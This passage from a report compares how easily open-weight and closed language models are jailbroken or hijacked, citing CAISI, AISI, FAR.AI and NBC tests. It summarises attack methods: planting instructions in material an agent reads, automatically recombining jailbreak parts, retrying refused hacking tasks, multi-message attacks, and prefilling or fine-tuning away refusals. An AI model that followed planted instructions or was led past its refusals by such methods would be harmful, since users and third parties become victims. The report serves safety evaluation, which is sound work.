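The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have also evaluated large open-weight models. Most of their published work on these models measures what a model can do, especially in hacking, and covers refusals mainly because they could lower the scores.

The exception is a September 2025 evaluation in which CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique on DeepSeek and US models. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1 and the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models combined. The four US models in the wider evaluation included gpt-oss, but the combined figure does not show how gpt-oss did. The evaluation and FAR.AI's results together suggest that DeepSeek's models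 remained easy to jailbreak over about a year of releases.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a legitimate task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on US frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Hijacking differs from a jailbreak because the user has asked for nothing harmful and is one of the victims.

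Two later CAISI evaluations did not include a jailbreak test. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability and political censorship, and CAISI (2026) assessed the capability of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, placing it about eight months behind the leading US models across five fields. The table shows the results of the hacking evaluations, with refusals in a separate column.

| Model | Refusals during the hacking tests | Hacking ability |
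|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Occasional, and overcome by repeating the task | Similar to a closed model released 5 months earlier on short tasks |
| Kimi K3 | Did not prevent it from attempting the work | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack, on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | None | Similar to a closed model from June 2026 on three simulated networks |

The first row comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). V4-Pro refused some tasks, mainly reverse engineering ones, but a few more attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

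For the second row, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released its weights. On a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so this shows that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network if someone gave it initial access.

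Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model, on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that a successful run cost about $42. Its performance in the tests also supports the suspicion that K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after security data was removed.

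K3.1 Pro refused nothing in these tests, but it refused nearly all of FAR.AI's direct requests for help with attacks. FAR.AI's requests were overtly harmful, whereas breaking into a simulated network resembles the work of a professional security tester. Developers have reason to allow such work, because a model that refused all of it would be useless to defenders. An attacker who can describe a crime as a security exercise may therefore not need a jailbreak.

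The government tests cannot show whether closed models refuse more than open-weight models. In the joint evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, and Faisal reports that AISI did the same with Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro was tested as Moonshot released it. The safeguards that the evaluators removed still apply to customers of the closed models, but people who download the Kimi weights face no such safeguards.

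### How closed models compare

FAR.AI's leaderboard of closed models measures how expensive it is to find a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built a toolkit that automatically recombines those parts, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It used the results to estimate how much an attacker with the toolkit but little expertise would have to spend.

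| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | none found, estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none found, estimated above $14,000 |

The most expensive models to break cost at least 240 times as much as the cheapest, so keeping weights private does not by itself make a model hard to jailbreak. These figures depend on FAR.AI's toolkit and are not market prices. A skilled attacker could do better, since expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The $14,000 figure for the most expensive models is extrapolated from failed attacks, so it is less certain than the $58 figure for the cheapest.

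The four models FAR.AI tested did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or a Kimi model, so the open and closed models can't be compared on a common scale. The public prompt that worked on V4-Pro would easily meet the definition of a universal jailbreak, and it took the attacker about 15 minutes. That puts V4-Pro closer to Grok 4.5 than to Claude Fable 5, but a found prompt and an automated search are too different to rank the models precisely.

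The Grok 4.5 results also show that testing with a single prompt can be misleading. In the 23-model test, the model gave only one partly harmful answer to the undisclosed prompt, but on the leaderboard it was the cheapest of the four models to break. In late 2025, the researcher who ran the 23-model test had found Grok 4, the predecessor of Grok 4.5, among the easiest models to jailbreak. xAI may have trained the newer model against the undisclosed prompt or blocked the prompt with a filter, without making other attacks much harder.

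Comparing open and closed models from the same company removes some of the differences between developers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* describes such a test by NBC News. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models gave explicit answers to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries. The closed GPT-5 gave none in 20 tests, but GPT-5-mini, a smaller closed model, complied in 49%. With only 20 tests, a model that failed 10% of the time would still pass them all about one time in eight, but the difference between GPT-5 and gpt-oss is far too large to be chance. The GPT-5-mini result again shows that closed models can be vulnerable.

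The undisclosed prompt succeeded on nearly every request to Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. For the closed Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's service returned empty responses to 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts with reasoning off and to all 179 with it on. A filter, possibly one that reads the model's reasoning, therefore accounts for much of Muse Spark's resistance. Without the filter, Muse Spark might be as easy to jailbreak as Maverick.

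Filters probably don't fully explain why the strongest closed models resist jailbreaks. In the 23-model test, Anthropic's service blocked about half of the requests to its newer Opus and Sonnet models, but sent no empty responses for Haiku 4.5, which also gave no harmful answers to the jailbreak prompt. Haiku's training may have been enough to resist that prompt, or Anthropic's filter for Haiku may send a short refusal instead of an empty response. If training was enough, developers of open-weight models could train for the same resistance, although an attacker could still use a prefill or fine-tune the refusals away.

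### Why audits cannot isolate the effect of sparse design

All the open-weight models with more than a trillion parameters in these audits are MoE models, so they have no dense counterparts of similar size. The largest dense model in the experiments described earlier is Llama 3.1 405B. Comparisons with closed models do not help, because developers rarely disclose whether those models are sparse. The table lists what differs between the models in the audits' closest comparisons.

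| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 with and without reasoning | Weights, requests and jailbreak prompt | Reasoning |
| Kimi K3 on two hosts | Weights | Reasoning, filter and host |
| Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 | Developer, requests and jailbreak prompt | Size, training and age |
| gpt-oss and GPT-5 | Developer | Weights, training, filters and number of tests |
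| DeepSeek-R1-0528 and US models | Jailbreaking technique | Developer, training, size and possibly filters and design |

Only the first comparison changes a single factor, which is reasoning, so none of them isolates the effect of sparse design. They do show that sparse design does not determine how well a model resists jailbreaks. Kimi K2.5 is sparse with or without reasoning, yet the attack success rate differed by 76 percentage points between the two settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with every request, but no one outside Anthropic knows whether it is sparse, so its failure is not evidence for or against either design.

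Auditors could remove the filters and control the reasoning themselves, but only a developer can provide a large MoE model and a large dense model that were trained for safety in the same way. Until a developer releases such a pair, Qwen's smaller matched models remain better evidence about the effects of sparse design than any audit of Kimi K3.

Audits also sample only a few of the possible attacks. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gave 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, one direct prompt at a time, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. It describes all its figures as lower bounds. Cisco found that, on open-weight models, attacks spread over several messages succeeded up to ten times as often as single-message attacks. The gap was at least 70 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, all dense models. Most audits of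 larger models used single messages, so they may understate how often a patient attacker would succeed.

A high success rate is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. One reliable attack is enough to show that a model's refusals can fail, and FAR.AI has shown this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3's resistance to the undisclosed prompt shows only that this prompt did not work when sent once per request with the model reasoning.
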